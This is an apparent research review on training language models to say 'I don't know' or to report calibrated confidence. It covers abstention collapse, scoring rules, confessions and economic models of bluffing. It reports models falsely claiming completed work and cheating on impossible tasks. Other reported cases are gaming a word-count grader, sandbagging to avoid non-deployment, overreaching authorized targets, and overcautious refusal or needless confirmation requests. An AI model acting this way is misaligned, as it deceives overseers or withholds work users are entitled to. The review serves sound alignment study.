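When given documents, Llama trained with TruthRL gave about 29 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Llama trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but also about 8 fewer right ones. That is a net gain if the error penalty L is above about 0.27. Without documents, the tradeoff was even better, with 43 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones.

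The new abstentions were largely appropriate. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the other 15.5%, whereas the version trained on right-or-wrong rewards was wrong on nearly all of them. The results were less favorable on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. When given documents, the TruthRL version got 15% right and abstained on 69%, while the right-or-wrong version got 26% right. Some of those extra right answers may have been lucky guesses, but the model was probably able to work out others.

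Wei and colleagues also tried to reward abstaining when the model really didn't know the answer. Before training, they asked the model each question 256 times. If it never answered correctly, they gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on that question during training. This lowered Llama's net score on CRAG (right answers minus wrong ones) from 37 to 33. They attribute the drop to the model's knowledge changing during training while the list of unknown questions stayed fixed.

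### How large the reward should be

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining r, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its confidence exceeds (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, giving thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 per hundred CRAG questions and right answers by 1.1. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only a further 3.6 per hundred and right answers by a further 6.1.

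In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with varying rewards. They used four-option questions from medical entrance exams and added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. The table again gives the percentages right, wrong and abstained.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained** | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
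| **−0.5** | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| **−0.25** | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| **0** | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| **0.3** | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining, from about −0.25 to 0.3, reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. The version of Qwen trained with a reward of 0.3 made 29 fewer errors per hundred questions than the version trained with −0.5, but it also gave about 13 fewer correct answers.

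These results look less impressive when compared with the untrained model. With a reward of 0, Qwen made as many errors as it had before training and got about ten fewer questions right. With a reward of 0.3, it made 17 fewer errors but also got 17 fewer questions right, so its net score at L = 1 stayed at about 38. At a penalty of L = 3, its score rose from about −17 to 17. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

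Granite abstained on 7% of questions at first, and on 78% when the reward for abstaining rose by a quarter of a point. A reward of 0 had worked well for Llama in TruthRL, so a developer can't just copy the value that suited another model.

Rewarding abstention also does nothing if the model never abstains. On math problems without answer options, Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of questions before training. Training therefore had almost no abstentions to reward, and the abstention rate ended at zero. Jha and colleagues then had the model first imitate examples in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the correct answers. Because these were chosen at random, the examples taught the model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. After the same kind of reward training, with a lower reward for abstaining, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Compared with training without the imitation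 stage, correct answers fell from 66% to 35%, while errors fell only from 34% to 26%.

### Training one model to obey a stated threshold

Training fixes how confident each of these models must be before it answers, so a hospital and a software company that wanted different thresholds would need different models. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one model to follow a threshold written in the prompt, such as an instruction to answer only if it is at least 70% confident.

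The obvious method is to choose a threshold at random for each training question, state it in the prompt and set the error penalty to match. Other researchers tried this with GRPO, but their model behaved the same way at every threshold. He et al. got the same result when they repeated the experiment, and they traced much of the problem to the step in GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

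Suppose four of eight replies are wrong and four abstain. At a threshold of 50%, an error loses 1 point, so the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each abstention an advantage of 1 and each error an advantage of −1. At 90%, an error loses 9 points, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, but the division produces the same advantages. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

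He and colleagues therefore dropped the division and kept the subtraction. In the example, the advantages become 0.5 and −0.5 at the lower threshold and 4.5 and −4.5 at the higher one. But the penalty grows without limit as the threshold nears 100%, so a few high-threshold questions can dominate training. To limit this, the researchers multiplied all three rewards by a factor that is smaller for higher thresholds. At 90%, for example, rewards of 1, 0 and −9 shrink to 0.1, 0 and −0.9. The best choice on each question stays the same because all the rewards shrink in proportion.

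They phase this shrinking in gradually. When they applied it in full from the start, the model did not learn to tell thresholds apart, and when they left it out, abstention rates swung sharply during training.

The smaller of the two models, with 4 billion parameters, abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and about 49% at a threshold of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL, the earlier method or a right-or-wrong reward barely changed. When the model had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right after the new training, slightly below the 58.2% it got after right-or-wrong training.

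Accuracy rose as coverage fell, so the model was following the threshold and also had some ability to tell which of its answers were wrong. On problems from AIME, a US math competition, the first answers it withheld as the threshold rose were mostly wrong. It also responded sensibly to thresholds of up to 95%, although training had used none above 90%.

Even so, 81% is well short of the requested 90%, and some misses were much larger than the average. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, fell short of the requested accuracy by about 37 percentage points on average. The same model trained only on right-or-wrong rewards did no worse. The new training reduced the model's losses by making it abstain more, but it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The training questions may be part of the reason, since half were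 math problems and the rest came with supporting paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. A model can learn from these to notice an unreliable calculation or a missing paragraph without learning to notice that it is misremembering a date.

### Paying models to admit that a task is impossible

A model working on long tasks can bluff about its own work as well as about facts. OpenAI found that o3 sometimes claimed to have completed work that it hadn't. The company's explanation is that a model can learn in training to trick an imperfect grader, because attempts that look successful earn high rewards.

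When OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5, it gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting what it couldn't do. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model lacked or were far too large to finish. For other tasks, OpenAI switched off a browsing tool, made it return errors, or removed something essential from the request, such as the image that a question was about. Because OpenAI had created each obstacle, it knew that an admission was true, which a grader of ordinary factual questions often can't know.

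OpenAI then measured how often the models misrepresented their reasoning or actions. On coding tasks, the rate was 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5. When tools were broken, it was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5, and when an image was missing, it was 87% and 9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole difference. The rates also count only failures to admit a problem, so a developer would also need to report how often the model abandons tasks it could have finished.

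Such rates depend heavily on the definition of deception. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the outside tester Apollo Research reports that a stricter definition reduced the rate on one impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%.

When OpenAI repeated its tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it also tested for two behaviors it had seen in an earlier model. One was asking the user for unnecessary confirmation, which is more like evasion than bluffing because a model can use it to put off work it could do.

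OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, concern a different response to difficult or impossible tasks, in which a model goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. That is reassuring, but a model that stays within its authorized target can still invent a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a revision made six days after publication, also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

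Anthropic's models have also cheated on impossible coding problems. *Section 4a*, an unofficial web page on the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rate as 37.5%, falling to 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%.

### Whether the habit carries over

A model trained to abstain on one subject can also abstain on questions it could have answered in another. Wei and colleagues gave their CRAG-trained Llama models grade-school math problems. One model had been trained to imitate examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answers to questions it had always got wrong. It abstained on 91% of the math problems and got 2% right, although the model without this training got 83% right. The TruthRL model got 85% right and 13% wrong, and abstained on 3%. It had kept its skill at math, but it still answered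 most of the problems it couldn't solve.

In the most striking example of transfer, Shi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions after training with 10% spoiled math problems, compared with 9% after ordinary training. But all of the answerable questions in their tests came from math and science, so the model could have been declining factual questions whether or not they were answerable.

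AbstentionBench is a better test because it mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from many fields. Pan and colleagues trained models on only 656 CRAG questions and tested them on the whole benchmark. They adjusted TruthRL's reward so that abstaining earned a higher reward on questions the model usually got wrong and a lower one on those it usually got right. Their version beat plain TruthRL on 17 of the benchmark's 31 parts, which is about what would be expected by chance, and each result comes from a single training run.

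GPT-5 improved least on the tests least like its training. It beat o3 by 30 to 78 percentage points on coding, broken tools and missing images, which resembled the impossible tasks it had trained on, but its recall on AbstentionBench rose by only 9 points. It would usually admit that an image was missing, but it still guessed at facts it was unsure of. On SimpleQA, without web access, it got 55% right and 40% wrong, which leaves only about 5% for abstentions.

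The rewards in TruthRL and the other experiments give one mark to a whole reply, which doesn't suit long answers. If a model is sure of twenty-five of the thirty claims in a biography, it shouldn't replace the whole biography with "I don't know". OpenAI checks long answers claim by claim. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with browsing available, the share of claims containing an error was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3. The error rate alone can't show how much of the improvement came from leaving out doubtful claims and how much from better searching or greater knowledge.

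A model with tools can often look up what it doesn't know. In the broken-tool tests, GPT-5 usually admitted its ignorance when it could not search. The academic experiments either gave the model a fixed set of documents or made it rely on memory, so they did not test whether it would search before saying "I don't know".

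## Why abstention rewards can silence a model, and how separate reports help

Rewarding a model for abstaining can lead it to abstain on nearly every question, including those it could answer, which is called abstention collapse. This happened to Granite when "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and TruthRL's model came close when simple rules replaced its grader.

### How early training tips into refusal

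Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, tracked the start of such a collapse in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. Abstentions soon vanished and accuracy rose with a right-or-wrong reward, but with TruthRL's rule, abstentions rose quickly and accuracy fell. In the worst case, with batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on every question and then stopped learning, because eight abstentions all earn the same reward.

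To find the cause, the researchers had Llama and a Qwen model answer each question eight times. They excluded the groups of replies from which a model could learn nothing about abstaining, such as those with only one kind of reply. Most of the remaining groups contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers.

Groups like that always make abstaining more likely, even if it earns only slightly more reward than a wrong answer. That is reasonable for a question the model got wrong every time. But training on one question also affects how the model responds to others, so it starts abstaining on questions it would have answered correctly. It also stops attempting questions it could have learned to answer. There seem to have been many of these, since the right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's accuracy from 39% to 56%.

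### Why the pull toward the original model fades

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Since the original model answers most questions, this penalty should pull a silent model back toward answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that under certain conditions the pull fades just when it is needed.

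They treat the decision to answer as a gate that opens with probability P. A number inside the model, v, sets P, and training moves v up or down. Two forces act on it:

- the push from the reward is P(1 − P) multiplied by the average score for answering;
- the pull from the KL penalty is P(1 − P) multiplied by the distance v has moved from its original value, and by the weight the developer gives the penalty.

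Both contain the factor P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers one question in a hundred, and about 0.0001 when it answers one in ten thousand. Training therefore has very little effect in either direction on a model that almost never answers.

Once a model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty for differing from the original model does much to make it answer again. The model learns whether answering brings more reward than abstaining only from the answers it gives, and it now gives hardly any. The penalty depends on how much the model's behavior differs from the original's. Going from one answer in ten thousand to two doubles the rate of answering but barely reduces that difference, so the penalty hardly falls.

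The total penalty for going silent is also small. If a model originally declined each question with a probability of 6%, as Llama did on average in the KARL experiments, never answering would give it a divergence of ln(1/0.06), or about 2.8 units, from the original model. Gao and colleagues gave the divergence a weight of 0.001, so the penalty would be about 0.003 points per question. The model lost about 0.17 points per question by answering as it originally did. Computing the divergence in the opposite direction would make the penalty for silence infinite, but developers don't normally use that version.

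### A rising reward and a silent model

Suppose a fifth of the training questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and the rest are hard, with a 25% chance. The error penalty is 4.5, so the model should answer only when it is more than 82% sure. On average, answering an easy question earns about 0.73 points and answering a hard one loses about 3.1.

| | Average reward | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
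| **Answers everything** | −2.36 | 100% |
| **Answers nothing** | 0 | 0% |
| **Answers only the easy questions** | 0.15 | 20% |

A model that goes from answering everything to answering nothing raises its average reward by 2.36 points, about 94% of the greatest possible improvement. A developer watching only that average would see it climb steeply and level off near zero, much as it would if training had worked. Che and colleagues show that during a collapse, the reward's distance from zero shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. To detect the collapse, the developer would also have to track coverage, preferably on questions the model is known to answer correctly.

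The collapse in their analysis requires three conditions. First, answering every question must lose points on average, as it does here, or training would not push the model toward silence. Second, the model must be able to abstain during training. Third, its decisions on different questions must depend on the same few settings and on a confidence signal with a limited range, so that losses on hard questions also make it abstain on easy ones. If the model had a separate setting for each question, it would learn to answer the easy ones and decline the rest.

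A model can recover in theory. It still answers a few questions, and a growing share of those answers are correct, which eventually reopens the gate. But if the confidence signal has a limited range, recovery can take far longer than a developer is likely to keep training.

### One wrong answer among seven abstentions

GRPO creates a separate problem by dividing by the standard deviation, a step He and colleagues dropped because it hid the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues work out how this division affects a model that has almost stopped answering.

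Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, abstaining seven times and answering wrongly once. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, the rewards are seven zeros and one −4.5, which have an average of −0.5625 and a standard deviation of about 1.49. The wrong answer's reward is 3.94 points below the average, and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about −2.65 (exactly −√7).

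| Error penalty | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| **4.5** | −0.5625 | 1.49 | −2.65 |
| **9** | −1.125 | 2.98 | −2.65 |

The result again does not depend on the size of the penalty. If the lone answer had been right, the same calculation would have given it an advantage of +√7.

If the answer is right with probability p, its average advantage is p√7 − (1 − p)√7, or (2p − 1)√7, which is positive whenever p is above 1/2. The developer chose a penalty of 4.5 to set the threshold at 0.82, but once answers are rare, training applies a threshold of 0.5. For a question the model would get right 70% of the time, answering loses 0.65 points on average under the stated rule, but the average advantage is about +1.06, so training makes the model more likely to answer.

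When the model answers such a question frequently, the penalty still makes it answer less often. The two effects balance at very roughly one answer per group. For questions with a chance of success between 50% and 82%, group size therefore determines how often the model abstains, although the developer probably chose that size to save computing time.

Some developers discard groups in which every reply earns the same reward and sample new ones. This doesn't prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues show that the model moves just as far toward silence for each reply it generates, but in fewer, larger steps.

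### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues also trained real models, using a method without the division to rule it out as the cause. Their mix of questions was similar to the one in the example above. Hard questions, which the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, made up 80% of the mix, and easy questions, which it got right at least 90% of the time, made up the other 20%. Each reply had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of answering.

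The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 three times and tested it on 500 easy questions that were not in its training data. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1%, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When the researchers forced the model to reply, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

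A comparison run had no reward signal on the hard questions but kept the KL penalty. The median stayed at 100%, which is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions had silenced the model on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the push from the reward measured zero and the pull from the KL penalty was almost zero.

The 7-billion-parameter version started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median was back at 100%, but the average was only 65%, so the model still declined many questions. This was a single run, so the timing of the recovery is only a rough guide.

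The tests also covered only two models from one family, used a mixture chosen so that answering everything would lose points, and did not include refusals in the model's own words. Training with TruthRL did not cause a runaway collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may not have met the condition on losses, and they point out that with a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50% anyway. The suggestion about the questions isn't entirely convincing, because untrained Llama gave more wrong answers than right ones in TruthRL's tests. The KARL pilot did collapse with a penalty of 1, so details such as the batch size probably matter too.

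### Rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, still rewards abstaining, but only when none of the eight attempts at a question is right. In that case, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. If at least one attempt is right, right answers earn 1, while abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. KARL rechecks whether the model can answer a question each time, instead of using a fixed list of unknown questions as Wei and colleagues tried, so the rewards can change as the model learns.

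Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the new reward and the other half use a right-or-wrong reward, which gives abstaining no advantage over a wrong answer. This lets the model improve its answers before it learns to decline. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

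The table gives the percentages right, wrong and abstained on Natural Questions.

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained** | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| **Right-or-wrong reward** | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| **TruthRL's reward** | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| **KARL** | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

Qwen goes nearly silent under TruthRL's reward but not under KARL, and both models get more questions right after KARL training than before. Which method is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. For Llama, KARL beats TruthRL's reward if the penalty is below about 1.5. For Qwen, KARL produces 14 more right answers per hundred questions than TruthRL's reward but also 19 more wrong ones, so it is better only if the penalty is below about 0.75. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models on a reliability measure that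 gives more credit for answering.

The reward itself favors answering. Suppose the other seven attempts at a question all give answers, each with probability p of being right. An abstention then earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷. Answering has the higher expected reward when p exceeds (1 − p)⁷, which happens when p is above about 20%. A hospital that wanted answers only above 90% confidence would need a different reward.

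The method also needs enough attempts and hard enough questions. With four attempts instead of eight, it more often misclassified questions the model could answer as ones it couldn't, and Llama's accuracy fell to 32%. After training on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, Llama abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions.

### Always answer, and say how sure

Che and colleagues propose fixing this by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, c, as a number from 0 to 1. Whoever deploys the model applies a threshold only after training, by withholding answers whose confidence is too low. A hospital and a software company can then use the same model with different thresholds.

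For this to work, the model has to do best by reporting its true chance of being right. A scoring rule with that property is called proper, and a common example is the Brier score, 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. With probability p the model scores 1 − (1 − c)², and with probability 1 − p it scores 1 − c². The average is

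p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p + 2pc − c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The report c appears only in the last term, which is zero when c equals p and negative otherwise. Feigned doubt and overconfidence therefore both lower the average score. If p is 0.7, for example, reporting 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while reporting 1 scores 0.70 and reporting 0.5 scores 0.75.

When a model reports its confidence separately, the gradient on that report is 2(p − c), where p is the chance that the answer is right and c is the reported confidence. The gradient is therefore largest when the report is least accurate. A model that reports zero confidence in an answer with a 95% chance of being right gets a strong gradient toward higher confidence, whereas a model that has learned to abstain almost every time gets almost no gradient toward answering. The model also answers every question, so it can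 learn from each answer.

Used alone, the Brier score can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. A model that honestly reports 30% confidence averages 0.79, but one that deliberately answers wrong and reports 0% scores a perfect 1. The reward therefore needs a bonus for correct answers. Che and colleagues show that a bonus of more than 1 point always makes a better answer worth more. With exactly 1 point, the incentive to improve disappears as the chance of success approaches zero.

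In their own tests, they set the bonus at 2 and used the same mixture of questions that had silenced the models. Among questions the smaller model could usually answer, the share with a reported confidence above 82% rose from 47% to around 80%. In a single run with the larger model, that share rose from 42% to 98%. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so these tests don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

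Requiring an answer also helps an overseer tell the honest abstainer from the evader in the earlier example. If both had to give an answer even when they reported low confidence, the overseer could count how many of the answers they would otherwise have withheld were right. An evader could still give wrong answers on purpose, but it would then lose the bonus.

### What confidence training has achieved

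Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence in its reply. Their method, RLCR, gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. They used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason for doubt.

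With a right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With RLCR, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced the gap to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward.

On six other sets of questions, RLCR's average gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for ordinary training and 40 for the untrained model. A 21-point gap is still too large for a user to rely on a threshold of 82%. The model could also give contradictory answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

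RLCR reduced accuracy more in a later test. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained several models on math problems and compared RLCR with a right-or-wrong reward. For a version of Llama, math accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%, while the confidence gap narrowed only from 35 to 29 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by only 2 points and the gap narrowed from 40 to 22. Lee and Lee were testing RLCR as a rival to their own method, which also has the model report its confidence in its reasoning. Their method preserved more accuracy, but the gap for Llama was still 25 points.

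One way to protect accuracy is to train a model's confidence ratings but not its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer first and then rate its confidence, and they trained only the rating. They used the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which gives log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer is about five times as large at 99% confidence as at 60%.

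Damani and colleagues point out that this score is unsafe to combine with a 1-point bonus for a correct answer. A model with a 10% chance of success would average about −0.23 if it tried and reported 10% confidence, but it would get 0 if it gave a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Rewarding Doubt avoids the problem because its confidence training can't change the answer.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the gap fell from 35 points to 2 and accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, which the model had not trained on, the gap fell from 45 points to 11. On a set of commonsense questions it went from 28 points to 29, although the ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. All the models tested had 9 billion parameters or fewer.

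### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) applies the same separation to admissions of misconduct. A model first replies to the user as usual, then receives an instruction to write a confession. This second output lists what the reply should have done, assesses whether it did so and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the reward for the reply, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

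In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the counts right. This trick can fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reports that it didn't meet the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5's reasoning model this way and tested it on tasks intended to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it confessed in about 91% of the cases where it misbehaved, but if it misbehaved in only a tenth, it confessed in about 56% of them. A developer would need to know how often the model confesses when it has misbehaved to judge how far to trust a confession that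 reports no misconduct.

In one experiment, a weak model graded both the trained model's replies and its separate confessions. The trained model learned to write replies that the grader wrongly marked as correct, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Over the same period, its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model may cheat on a task but confess honestly because honesty is the easier way to earn reward for the confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader is more likely to earn reward. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but an honest confession would succeed more often because the model can easily show how it cheated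 and the grader can verify it. This argument assumes that honest admissions are more convincing than lies, which may not hold if the model is much better at lying than the grader is at checking. Confidence scores are less vulnerable to this problem because the trainer compares them with a known answer.

Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not notice its mistake. A model can't confess an error it is unaware of. On a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, Barak and colleagues also found that confessions appeared to decline after training. The prompt warned the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did this to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but an overseer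 would want to know the motive most of all.

A more basic objection is that misconduct is still rewarded. Barak and colleagues compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, and they acknowledge that it collects a reward for confessing and keeps the reward it got by cheating. In the word-count example, training would still encourage the false labels. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behavior but do not prevent it.

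The developer can use a confession to find the weakness in the grader and fix it, for example by having a program count the words. Cheating then no longer raises the model's score, whether or not the model admits to it. Until the grader is fixed, the model still has as much reason to cheat, even though it is more honest about doing so. Taking points away for confessed faults would not solve this, because it would give the model a reason to stop confessing.

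## Why experts bluff and informed parties plead ignorance

A tester or developer can decide how many points "I don't know" earns, but most other overseers can't set the reward so directly. When a minister asks a scientist for advice, or an investor reads a company's filing, a claim of ignorance changes their opinion of whoever made it. People consider this before they speak. Some bluff and others plead ignorance, depending on what they have to lose, and economists have modeled both responses.

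### Experts with a reputation to protect

In the working paper *I Don't Know* (2018), Matthew Backus and Andrew Little quote the economist Steven Levitt, who could recall only a handful of times when someone in a company had said "I don't know" in front of their boss. They also quote Daryl Morey, who later became a basketball executive. Interviewers at the consulting firm McKinsey told Morey he wasn't certain enough of his opinions. When he answered that he wasn't certain, they pointed out that clients were paying half a million dollars a year.

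The published version of *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models the head of an environmental agency who has to decide how strictly to regulate a chemical and asks a scientist whether it is harmful. The scientist may or may not be competent, and the research may or may not settle the question. A competent scientist learns the answer if the research settles the question, and otherwise learns that it doesn't. An incompetent scientist can't tell whether the research settles it. A question counts as unanswerable if the available evidence can't settle it, even if the answer emerges later, as it does after a close election.

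The agency head wants to know when the scientist is guessing. Suppose the chemical is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and a policy scores 1 if it fits the facts perfectly and 0 if it is completely wrong. Moderate regulation then scores 0.75 either way. If the agency head treats a guess as knowledge and chooses an extreme policy, that policy is equally likely to score 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5.

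The scientist cares mainly about looking competent. Suppose there are 100 scientists, half of them competent, and each gets a question that has a one-in-five chance of being answerable. Of the 50 competent ones, 10 know the answer and 40 don't, and none of the 50 incompetent ones know. If all are honest, 90 say "I don't know", and 40 of them are competent, so the agency head puts the chance that such a scientist is competent at 0.44. The 10 who give an answer are all competent, so for them the agency head puts it at 1. A scientist who doesn't know can therefore raise the agency head's estimate from 0.44 to 1 by making up an answer, so scientists won't all stay honest.

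### Why checking the answer does little

Checking later who was right doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the agency head eventually learns whether the chemical was harmful, a scientist who guessed has a 50% chance of being wrong. But a competent scientist with an unanswerable question guesses no better than an incompetent one, so a wrong answer shows that the scientist didn't know but not why, just as "I don't know" would have. The agency head's belief in the scientist's competence should be 0.44 in either case. A guess therefore leads to a belief of 1 half the time and 0.44 the other half, or 0.72 on average, compared with 0.44 for admitting ignorance.

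A penalty for errors discourages guessing on a test because the tester commits to it in advance. The agency head can penalize the scientist only by thinking less of them, and a reasonable agency head won't lower that opinion further than the evidence justifies.

This result depends on Backus and Little's strict assumption that competent and incompetent experts behave the same way when their incentives are identical, and that the agency head reasons accordingly even after an unexpected answer. Without this assumption, the agency head could treat every wrong answer as proof of incompetence. A coin-flip guess would then be worth 0.5, which still beats the 0.44 from admitting ignorance. But if 80% of scientists were competent, admitting ignorance would leave the agency head's belief in a scientist's competence at 0.76, and scientists could still be honest.

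Backus and Little consider such harsh beliefs unreasonable, but real clients may well hold them. Many people probably think less of an adviser who was confidently wrong than of one who admitted doubt, so checking answers may help more than the model implies. Backus and Little acknowledge that checking also gives experts a reason to gather information.

### What a difficulty check adds

A difficulty check establishes whether a question could have been answered at all, not whether the answer given was right. It works because a competent expert knows more than an incompetent one even when neither can answer the question.

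The next table gives the agency head's belief that the scientist is competent after such a check, if everyone is expected to be honest.

| | Question was answerable | Question was unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Says "I don't know"** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Gives an answer** | 1 | 0 |

If the question was answerable, a competent scientist would have answered it, so "I don't know" shows that the scientist is incompetent. If it was unanswerable, every scientist should have said "I don't know", so that reply leaves the estimated probability that the scientist is competent at its initial 0.5. Anyone who answered an unanswerable question was bluffing, even if the guess was right.

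Competent scientists who don't know the answer can be sure that the check will support them. They get 0.5 for admitting it and 0 for guessing. An incompetent scientist has to play the odds:

- admitting ignorance is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40;
- guessing is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20.

Both kinds of scientist now do better by being honest. More generally, if a share g of experts are competent and a share e of questions are answerable, both kinds stay honest as long as e is no more than g/(1 + g). If half of the experts are competent, that limit is one-third.

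When half of the questions are answerable, admitting ignorance is worth only 0.25 to an incompetent scientist and guessing is worth 0.50, so the incompetent start to bluff again. They don't all bluff, because then only competent scientists would say "I don't know", and admitting ignorance would become the better choice. Under Backus and Little's formula, they bluff half the time. At that rate, the two choices are worth the same, and an answer to an answerable question and an admission on an unanswerable one both leave a two-thirds belief that the scientist is competent. Once two-thirds of the questions are answerable, incompetent scientists always bluff, because the check would be too likely to expose them if they admitted ignorance.

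Easier questions can therefore make decisions worse. In this example, the average policy scores about 0.79 when a third of the questions are answerable, but 0.78 when half are. Although the competent scientists know more, the incompetent ones bluff more often, so the agency head can no longer fully trust anyone who gives an answer. The loss is small here, and it reverses as more questions become answerable.

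A difficulty check also can't make experts report the right answer. An expert who knows that the chemical is harmful would pass the check just as easily by calling it safe. So the expert has to care at least slightly about the policy, or the agency head has to check the answer as well.

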